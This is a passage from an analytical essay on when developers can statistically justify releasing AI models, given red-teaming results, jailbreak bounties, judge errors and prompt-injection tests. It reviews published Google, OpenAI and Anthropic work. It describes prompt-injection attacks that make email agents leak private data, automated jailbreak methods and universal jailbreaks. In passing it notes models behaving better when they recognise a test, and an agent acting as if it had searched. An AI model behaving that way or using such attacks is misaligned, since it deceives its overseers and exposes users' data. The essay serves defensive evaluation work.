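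The required shift depends on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds then have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Attack campaigns fit the same formula. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds by

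$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If an attacker that beats 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If another attacker also beats 90% of unsafe models but beats 85% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts those odds by only a third, and five failures are still slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first attacker. Kaur concludes that an attacker's value as a test depends on how well it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, which an attack success rate alone cannot show.

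How much this matters depends on the definition of an acceptable model. If "acceptable" means that no attacker within the budget succeeds more than 0.1% of the time, such an attacker cannot beat acceptable models 85% of the time. An attacker that appears to do so must have more access or resources than the budget allows, or a judge that counts harmless replies as successes. Otherwise $q_0$ is close to zero, and the developer needs to know the attacker's success rate against unsafe models. The developer can estimate this rate using tests with planted weaknesses, though Kaur warns that a model that recognises a test and behaves better would make the estimate too high.

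Kaur works in industry, at APIsec Research Labs, and companies that sell security testing stand to gain from an argument for using skilled attack campaigns over public prompt lists. But the mathematics is easy to check, and Kaur says that it is elementary. The less certain inputs are the harm rates, which Kaur assumes, and $q_0$ and $q_1$, which are illustrative.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

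A developer can get more from each query by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful reply, instead of recording only whether one reply was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 test queries and estimate each one's probability of producing the harmful behaviour.
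2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve relating these probabilities to how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln p_n \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ come from the fit. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the number of zeros. The curve then predicts a 1% chance for the worst query in 10,000 and a 10% chance for the worst in 100,000. A test that never produced a harmful reply could still give warning of a query that fails one time in ten.

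Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

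Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched ordinary sampling's estimates of the probability of any harmful reply while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They altered a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

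They also show how much risk a test can miss when it checks only one reply per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when 10,000 replies were sampled for each request. An innocent rewording of one request raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

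Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case on unseen queries and reported good accuracy. But their data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so most of the unseen queries were new wordings of requests already in the test set. Predicting the worst case for new kinds of request would be harder.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behaviour in models available only through an interface. They generate prompts from a precisely defined distribution and move in stages towards those that cause more severe behaviour. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the behaviour reached in the last one, sometimes from as few as 200 evaluations. They tested the method on overlong and repetitive replies, not on misuse, and they say that their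 probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour rates with the rates found after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted each kind of misbehaviour. Their forecasts differed from the later rates by a factor of about 1.75 on average. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

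The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues also point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

These methods all estimate harm for queries from a fixed source, which in the safety game means a fixed attacker strategy, so none of them bounds the worst-case harm rate. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. The forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating harm from ordinary use and from known attacks repeated on a large scale than from an attacker searching for new attacks.

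### Errors by the judge

Every figure so far depends on the judge. Let $s$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If the true harm rate is $p$, the measured rate $m$ will on average be

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The paper estimates $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled replies and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

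Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how much the choice of judge matters. They gave the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to eight automated judges. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Harmful replies caught, out of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, out of 992 | Measured harm rate |
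|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed most of the harmful replies, and most of its flags were false alarms. These errors happened to nearly cancel out, so its overall rate is only one point too high. The judges also differed on which model was safer. The HarmBench classifier's rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation's were 3.5% and 7.7%. The labels are a reference point from a single human labeller, and other people might disagree with some of them.

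False alarms cause the most trouble when harm is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 2% of the harmless replies in the table. At that rate, a defender with a true harm rate of 0.1% would appear to have a harm rate of about 2.1%. Subtracting the estimated false-alarm rate would not help much, because the estimate from 992 labelled replies is accurate only to within about 0.9 percentage points, which is nine times the true harm rate.

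Weak judges make the correction less stable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors in calibrating the judge grow in proportion to $1/(s-f)$. For OpenAI Moderation in the table, this factor is about 4.4.

People can remove most false alarms by checking every flagged reply, which is practical when there are few of them. Missed harms are harder to deal with because nothing marks them out. If the judge flags nothing in $n$ independent trials, the 95% bound on the measured rate is about $3/n$, and since $m$ is at least $sp$,

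$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}$$

approximately. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1% for a perfect judge. It rises to 1.3% if the judge misses 23.6% of harmful replies, as FAR.AI's evaluators did with successful jailbreaks, and to 5% if the judge catches only one in five. A clean result gives no information about $s$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) therefore argues that a judge's report of 0% cannot bound the true rate at all without independent human labels.

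Those labels should come from replies to the same kinds of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges do only slightly better than chance under attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The finding needs some care because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that most judges get right, and the study can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed.

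### From evasion effort to expected harm

A harm rate doesn't measure how much damage will follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate that damage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

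Hired testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. It adds time for each account ban they would have suffered. The result is $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a novice without safeguards in the way would make $Q$ requests a day, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

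where $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of causing the harm after $t$ days of effort, without and with safeguards. The equation means that safeguards do not change what a novice can eventually achieve, only how long it takes. The expected harm that the assistant adds each year is

$$aD\int_0^\infty \big[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\big]\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from each success, $p_{\text{none}}$ is the chance of success with no assistant, and $f_T$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying.

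As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 50 people a year make an attempt, and those who put in enough days each have a 10% chance of success. Evading the safeguards adds 30 days to a project that would otherwise take 20.

| Situation | Days needed | People willing to spend that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 3 |
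| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 5% | 0.25 |

The assistant adds 0.2 successes a year with safeguards, compared with 2.95 without them. Most of the benefit comes from people giving up, so the estimate depends heavily on their patience, which the safeguard test does not measure.

The estimate may also stop being valid after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, the 30 extra days disappear for every user. Clymer and colleagues simulate this and find, with their example settings, that risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because novices still need time to carry out their projects. In their example, the developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month. The argument holds only while the developer keeps that promise, and it would fail for harms that a user could cause within days.

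Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Only the evasion times come from the safeguard test. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's patience. They also judge how much the AI would help, using separate tests of its abilities. The toy model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.

Claims about cost need the same scrutiny as claims about time. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than \$30,000 to spend. FAR.AI found that a universal jailbreak cost an average of more than \$14,000 for the two models that resisted its attacks. Because \$14,000 is well below the \$30,000 limit, this result does not show that a novice could not afford one.

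### A model risk statement

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes what counts as one trial, the number of replies per prompt, and the attacker's success rate against a model known to be unsafe.

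The statement below, whose figures are invented, adds a budget and an expiry date. In the example, all 60 independently trained attackers failed, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 6.0% on the chance that the judge would report a success for another such attacker. The judge caught 190 of 200 replies that people had labelled harmful, so with 97.5% confidence it catches at least 91% of harmful replies. Dividing 6.0% by 0.91 gives an upper bound of 6.6% on the chance that another such attacker would succeed, whether or not the judge caught it. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 95%.

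| Part | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | The release version with its standard filters and default reasoning setting | Chosen |
| Harm | A detailed, usable answer to any of 50 listed requests about chemical weapons | Chosen; assumed to represent what attackers would ask |
| Attacker class | Language models trained from scratch by one published method, seeing only the defender's text | Chosen; assumed to resemble real attackers |
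| Budget | 20,000 queries and \$2,000 of computing per attacker | Measured; assumed to match real attackers' resources |
| Result | None of 60 attackers succeeded | Measured |
| Check on the attackers | The same method succeeded in 27 of 30 runs against copies with planted weaknesses | Measured; assumed to hold for natural weaknesses |
| Judge | An automated judge that caught 190 of 200 harmful replies; people checked every flag | Measured; assumed to hold for replies to new attacks |
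| Bound | A new attacker of this class, with this budget, has at most a 6.6% chance of success | Calculated |
| Confidence | At least 95% | Calculated; assumes independent attackers and one test planned in advance |
| Untested assumptions | Human experts and other training methods do no better; the parameters do not leak; the defender does not behave better when it recognises a test | Assumed |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the defender changes or someone publishes a working attack | Chosen; assumes that attacks improve little before then |

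The condition about a single planned test matters because a developer who keeps testing checkpoints until one passes is more likely to pass by luck.

A developer with a tolerance of 0.1% could not use this result to justify release. With the same judge and confidence, it would need about 4,100 independently trained attackers, and all of them would have to fail. At \$2,000 each, they would cost about \$8 million, and the bound would still cover only attackers trained by that one method.

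## What would a usable stopping rule look like, and how close is current practice?

A usable stopping rule needs a comparison that a developer can make. The developer can put an upper bound on how often stated kinds of attackers succeed within a stated budget, then compare it with a tolerance chosen beforehand. Exploitability matters only if the defender fails this test and the developer has to decide whether to train further.

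### The rule, step by step

1. Write down who might attack and what they can see, which outcomes count as harm, what each attacker can spend, how high a chance of success is tolerable, and what share of ordinary requests the defender may refuse. Decide how many release tests to allow and what total chance of a false pass is acceptable.
2. Train the defender. Measure progress as often as necessary with development attackers, whose results never count towards release.
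3. Choose one version, check it against the refusal limit, and freeze it together with its filters and settings.
4. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch against the frozen defender, until their success levels off or the budget runs out. Check each kind on planted weaknesses, replay older attacks, and give human testers the same task.
5. For each kind of attacker, calculate an upper confidence bound on the chance that another one like it would succeed. Go on only if every bound is below the tolerance.
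6. Give some attackers a larger budget. If success is still climbing, raise the budget for the whole test or find good evidence that real attackers cannot spend more.
7. Run the test again with a kind of attacker that played no part in training or development, preferably one built by outsiders. Release the defender only if it passes.

Replaying older attacks in step 4 is useful even when new attackers are available, because fresh attacks are not always stronger. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran three attack methods against eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than those developed against the defence itself. They suspect that the defended model sometimes gave the search poor feedback.

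Adding more kinds of attacker in step 5 does not raise the chance of a false pass, because a defender that is too weak against one kind must still pass the test against that kind, however well it does against the others.

### Two runs with invented numbers

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads and answers email, and wants to stop attackers from getting private data out of it by sending messages with hidden instructions. Each attacker's campaign may use either 10,000 queries and \$500 of computing or 20 hours of one person's work. The attacker then picks one email, and the campaign succeeds if that email makes the agent leak private data from a mailbox the attacker has never seen.

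The company expects at most 40 campaigns a year and can accept two successes, so its tolerance is 5%. The agent may refuse no more than 1% of ordinary tasks. The company allows two release tests and accepts a total false-pass chance of 5%, so each test uses a 97.5% upper bound.

During training, the co-trained attacker's success fell to 0.2% and stayed there. The company froze the agent and began the first test.

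| Attackers | First test: successes | Upper bound | Second test: successes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language models | 0 of 75 | 4.8% | 0 of 75 | 4.8% |
| Search attackers | 4 of 75 | 13.1% | 0 of 75 | 4.8% |
| Human testers | 9 of 75 | 21.6% | 0 of 75 | 4.8% |
| Outside team's attackers | Not run | – | 0 of 75 | 4.8% |

The first version fails. People succeeded 12% of the time, more than twice the tolerance, so it would fail even without a confidence bound. Three of the four successful search attackers needed the last quarter of their budget, which suggests that a larger budget would have produced more successes.

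The company then trains a copy of the agent specifically to resist the 13 successful emails. The copy fails on only 1% of new mailboxes and stays within the refusal limit, so these attacks give no reason to think the best achievable agent would fail more often than the tolerance allows. The company resumes training and includes the 13 emails.

The second version withstands all 300 campaigns. To check whether the attack budget was large enough, the company also trains 15 attackers with four times the resources, and none of them succeeds. Fifteen attackers are too few for a tight bound, but if the larger budget had raised the success rate to 30%, the chance of all 15 failing would have been below 1%. The company can release the agent, though it has little evidence about attackers unlike the four kinds it tested.

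### How strict the test is

Passing this test is hard even for a good agent. If every campaign had a 1% chance of success, the agent would be five times better than required, but it would withstand all 300 campaigns only about 5% of the time. The company could instead plan 202 campaigns of each kind and allow up to four successes per kind. This gives the same protection against a false pass, and the good agent would pass about 80% of the time.

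However, if the larger test finds a working attack, the company can hardly release the agent without fixing it. The fix creates a new defender, which the test did not cover.

The second test needs fresh attackers and takes 1,500 hours of human work and \$142,500 of computing, including the larger-budget check. A failing test can be much cheaper, because a company that allows no successes can stop at the first one. If 12% of human campaigns succeed, the first success comes after about eight campaigns on average. Running the cheapest attackers first therefore saves money without weakening the test.

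Starting all the attackers from one partly trained model would save more, but 75 attackers would no longer count as 75 independent trials. A stricter tolerance increases the work required much faster. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the human testers alone would need about 60,000 hours for a single test.

### Testing one version after another

A developer may be tempted to test every saved version of the defender and release the first one that passes. Suppose that each version is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is

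$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

if the tests are independent. The developer would probably release an unacceptable model and could truthfully report that it had passed a test with 95% confidence.

The simplest remedy is to choose one version using the development attackers and run the release test only on that version. Developers who expect to need more tests can divide the 5% error rate among them. With 20 planned tests, each gets 0.25%. At a tolerance of 5%, each test then needs 117 clean campaigns of each kind, only about twice the 59 needed when there is a single test.

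If the developer doesn't know how many tests it will need, it can give the first one 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first three tests then need 72, 86 and 99 clean campaigns of each kind, and each later test needs about 14 more than the last. The calculation holds even if the developer changes the defender in response to each failure, as long as each test uses new attackers.

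The need for new attackers conflicts with good security practice, because a developer should train against any attack known to work. After that training, testing with the same attack shows only whether the model learned to resist it, which can be misleading. In Google's tests, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against its successor, Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on adversarial examples. When the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. They write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

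Keeping a known attack out of training to preserve the test would leave users exposed to it, so developers need to move every successful test attack into the training set and build new attackers for the next test.

### When no amount of training is enough

The specially trained copy in the worked example can also help show when no permissible defender can meet the tolerance. As in the double-oracle bracket, the lowest harm rate that any permissible defender can reach against a fixed mixture of attacks is never higher than the game value. If the copy had still failed 12% of the time, the game value would probably have been at least 12%, well above the 5% tolerance, though better training might have produced a copy that failed less often. A low failure rate would be weaker evidence that the tolerance can be met, since new attackers might find other ways to beat the copy.

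A developer in that position has to change the game, for example by adding a safeguard outside the trained model. After the untrusted text, Shi and colleagues inserted a warning to Gemini not to expose private information. In the scenario where the attack had succeeded 94.6% of the time, the warning reduced its success rate to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on the older Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the improvement came from the warning and only a little from adversarial training. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private data with someone they trust.

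Another option is to make false alarms less disruptive, so that the filters can be stricter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that hand certain queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. This let Anthropic tune the filters conservatively, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

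Developers can also restrict access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic initially offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If neither filters nor restricted access brings the risk below the tolerance, the developer should not release the model.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's published tests of Gemini cover some steps of the rule well. Shi and colleagues used three automated attackers. TAP rewrites promising attacks in ordinary language. Actor-critic pairs a model that writes attacks with one that suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. In both scenarios below, the attacker tries to steal a passport number. Google's adversarial training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

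| Scenario | Attacker | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training almost eliminated the random-token attacks but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. For TAP, most of the gain disappeared when the agent used a tool it hadn't seen in training.

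Google did not use these results to decide when to stop. Shi and colleagues say that they left the underlying training regime unchanged and did not influence the choice of final model beyond the normal selection process. The published procedure has no tolerance to compare with the success rates. It also lacks the confirmation in step 7, because the same three attack methods were used to generate the training examples and to run the final test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that any protection against other methods is "unquantifiable". They tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so the success rates do not directly measure the risk to users.

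Google's later work comes closer to testing the complete defender. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. Google catalogues attacks from human testers, automated attackers, a reward programme and public reports, generates variants, and divides the variants into training and validation sets. The validation examples are new to the defence, but they come from the same catalogue as the training examples, so testing on them cannot replace testing against an attacker with new methods either.

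OpenAI uses a stronger attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a trained language model that can try out attacks in a simulator before using them. The attacker also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI reports that the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it has found strategies human testers missed.

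OpenAI describes a loop of attacks and fixes with no end point. A newly found class of attack led to the December 2025 update. OpenAI did not publish the attack success rate before or after that update, the rate it would accept, or any test of the new version by attackers from outside the loop. Readers can tell that the agent improved against attacks OpenAI had found, but not how much it improved against others.

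### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's tests of its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse come closest to the rule, because Anthropic fixed a refusal limit before measuring robustness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of the filters to flag 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, then challenged people to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.

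They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table combines their figures with those for the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Filter system | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
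| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the evidence that it is better than the others is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. The chance of finding one or none would have been about 12% even if the queries were independent, which they were not, because each tester learns from earlier attempts.

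Measuring success per query also understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest against an earlier version of the filters, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is about one winning team per 75,000 chats, but at least one per 85 participants. A stopping rule that sets a tolerance per campaign needs a per-participant figure.

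The tests of the two-stage system show why step 7 matters. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had released the system based on the bounty would have been relying on a result that stronger testers had overturned.

Time and effort, rather than a statistical bound, seem to have determined when these tests ended. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier two-month bounty in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and Anthropic reports that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries in real traffic. A stopping rule would need to compare the test results with a tolerance, but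 Anthropic gives no vulnerability rate that would have blocked deployment.

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 exposed a different gap. Anthropic, government bodies and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which it uncovered a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities.

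Anthropic was looking for jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, while the government apparently considered a narrower bypass serious enough to act on. The written definition of harm and the tolerance from step 1 would have exposed this disagreement before the launch, though they would not have forced the two sides to agree.

### The November 2026 pause

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, that Anthropic's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and is to last until the filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing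 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

Anthropic announced a separate delay to training at the same time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and will last at least six weeks, and that no specific incident prompted it. Only the release pause depends on how well the misuse filters work.

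A stopping rule must allow for no release, and the pause is the clearest case among these companies of a developer accepting that outcome. Anthropic also chose to work on the filters, which fits the claim that more training of the model is not always the answer. But in the quoted explanation, Amodei does not say which attackers the filters failed against, how often they failed, or what result would end the pause. Outsiders will therefore be unable to check whether the filters have reached the standard when releases resume.

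No leading developer appears to have published an exploitability threshold, meaning an attack success rate above which it would withhold a model. The thresholds in their safety policies are based on a model's capabilities instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among their common elements. These are points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm and require new safeguards. The policies also include conditions for halting deployment. A capability threshold can establish that a developer needs strong safeguards without specifying how hard they must be to break.

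A developer would also have to resist pressure to change a published number. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by someone who pushed for the change, describes how the third version of Anthropic's policy moved away from the impression of hard, binding commitments, and adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Flexibility is reasonable when threats and test methods change quickly, but the rule is weaker if a developer can raise its tolerance after seeing a bad result. Publishing the tolerance before the test and explaining any later change could reduce this problem.

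### Does rapid patching replace a stopping point?

Being able to fix weaknesses as people find them does not establish whether a particular version of a model is safe enough to release, though developers of hosted models can argue that it removes the need for a final test. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and Gavish likewise says it is not a problem that a company solves before moving on. Google can block an urgent attack with a simple configuration change, which takes less time than retraining a model. These are good reasons to keep hardening a product after release.

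A simple calculation separates what patching can do from what earlier training can do. Suppose outsiders discover $N$ working attacks a year, each causing $u$ harmful outcomes a day. If the developer takes $d$ days to notice an attack and $f$ days to fix it, the expected number of harmful outcomes in a year is

$$N\,u\,(d+f)$$

With 10 attacks a year, each causing 100 harmful outcomes a day and taking four days to notice and one day to fix, the total is 5,000 harmful outcomes a year. An instant fix would still leave 4,000, because they occur in the four days before anyone notices. Hardening the defender before release so that outsiders find only one attack a year would reduce the total to 500. An attacker who keeps a method secret makes $d$ much larger, and fast patching doesn't help until someone notices the attack.

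Fixes can also be narrow. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the filter stops the known technique but much weaker evidence that it stops variants, where KataGo's training against the ring attack fell short.

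The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues patches jailbreaks more aggressively than most developers. It adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Even so, it does not release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds its threshold.

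How much a developer can rely on patching after release depends on the harm. A developer may be justified in tolerating more exploitability in an email agent that could leak a few calendar entries, if it can detect and stop the attack within hours. Instructions for a weapon remain usable after the developer fixes the filter that let them through. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded, so all of its testing has to come before release.
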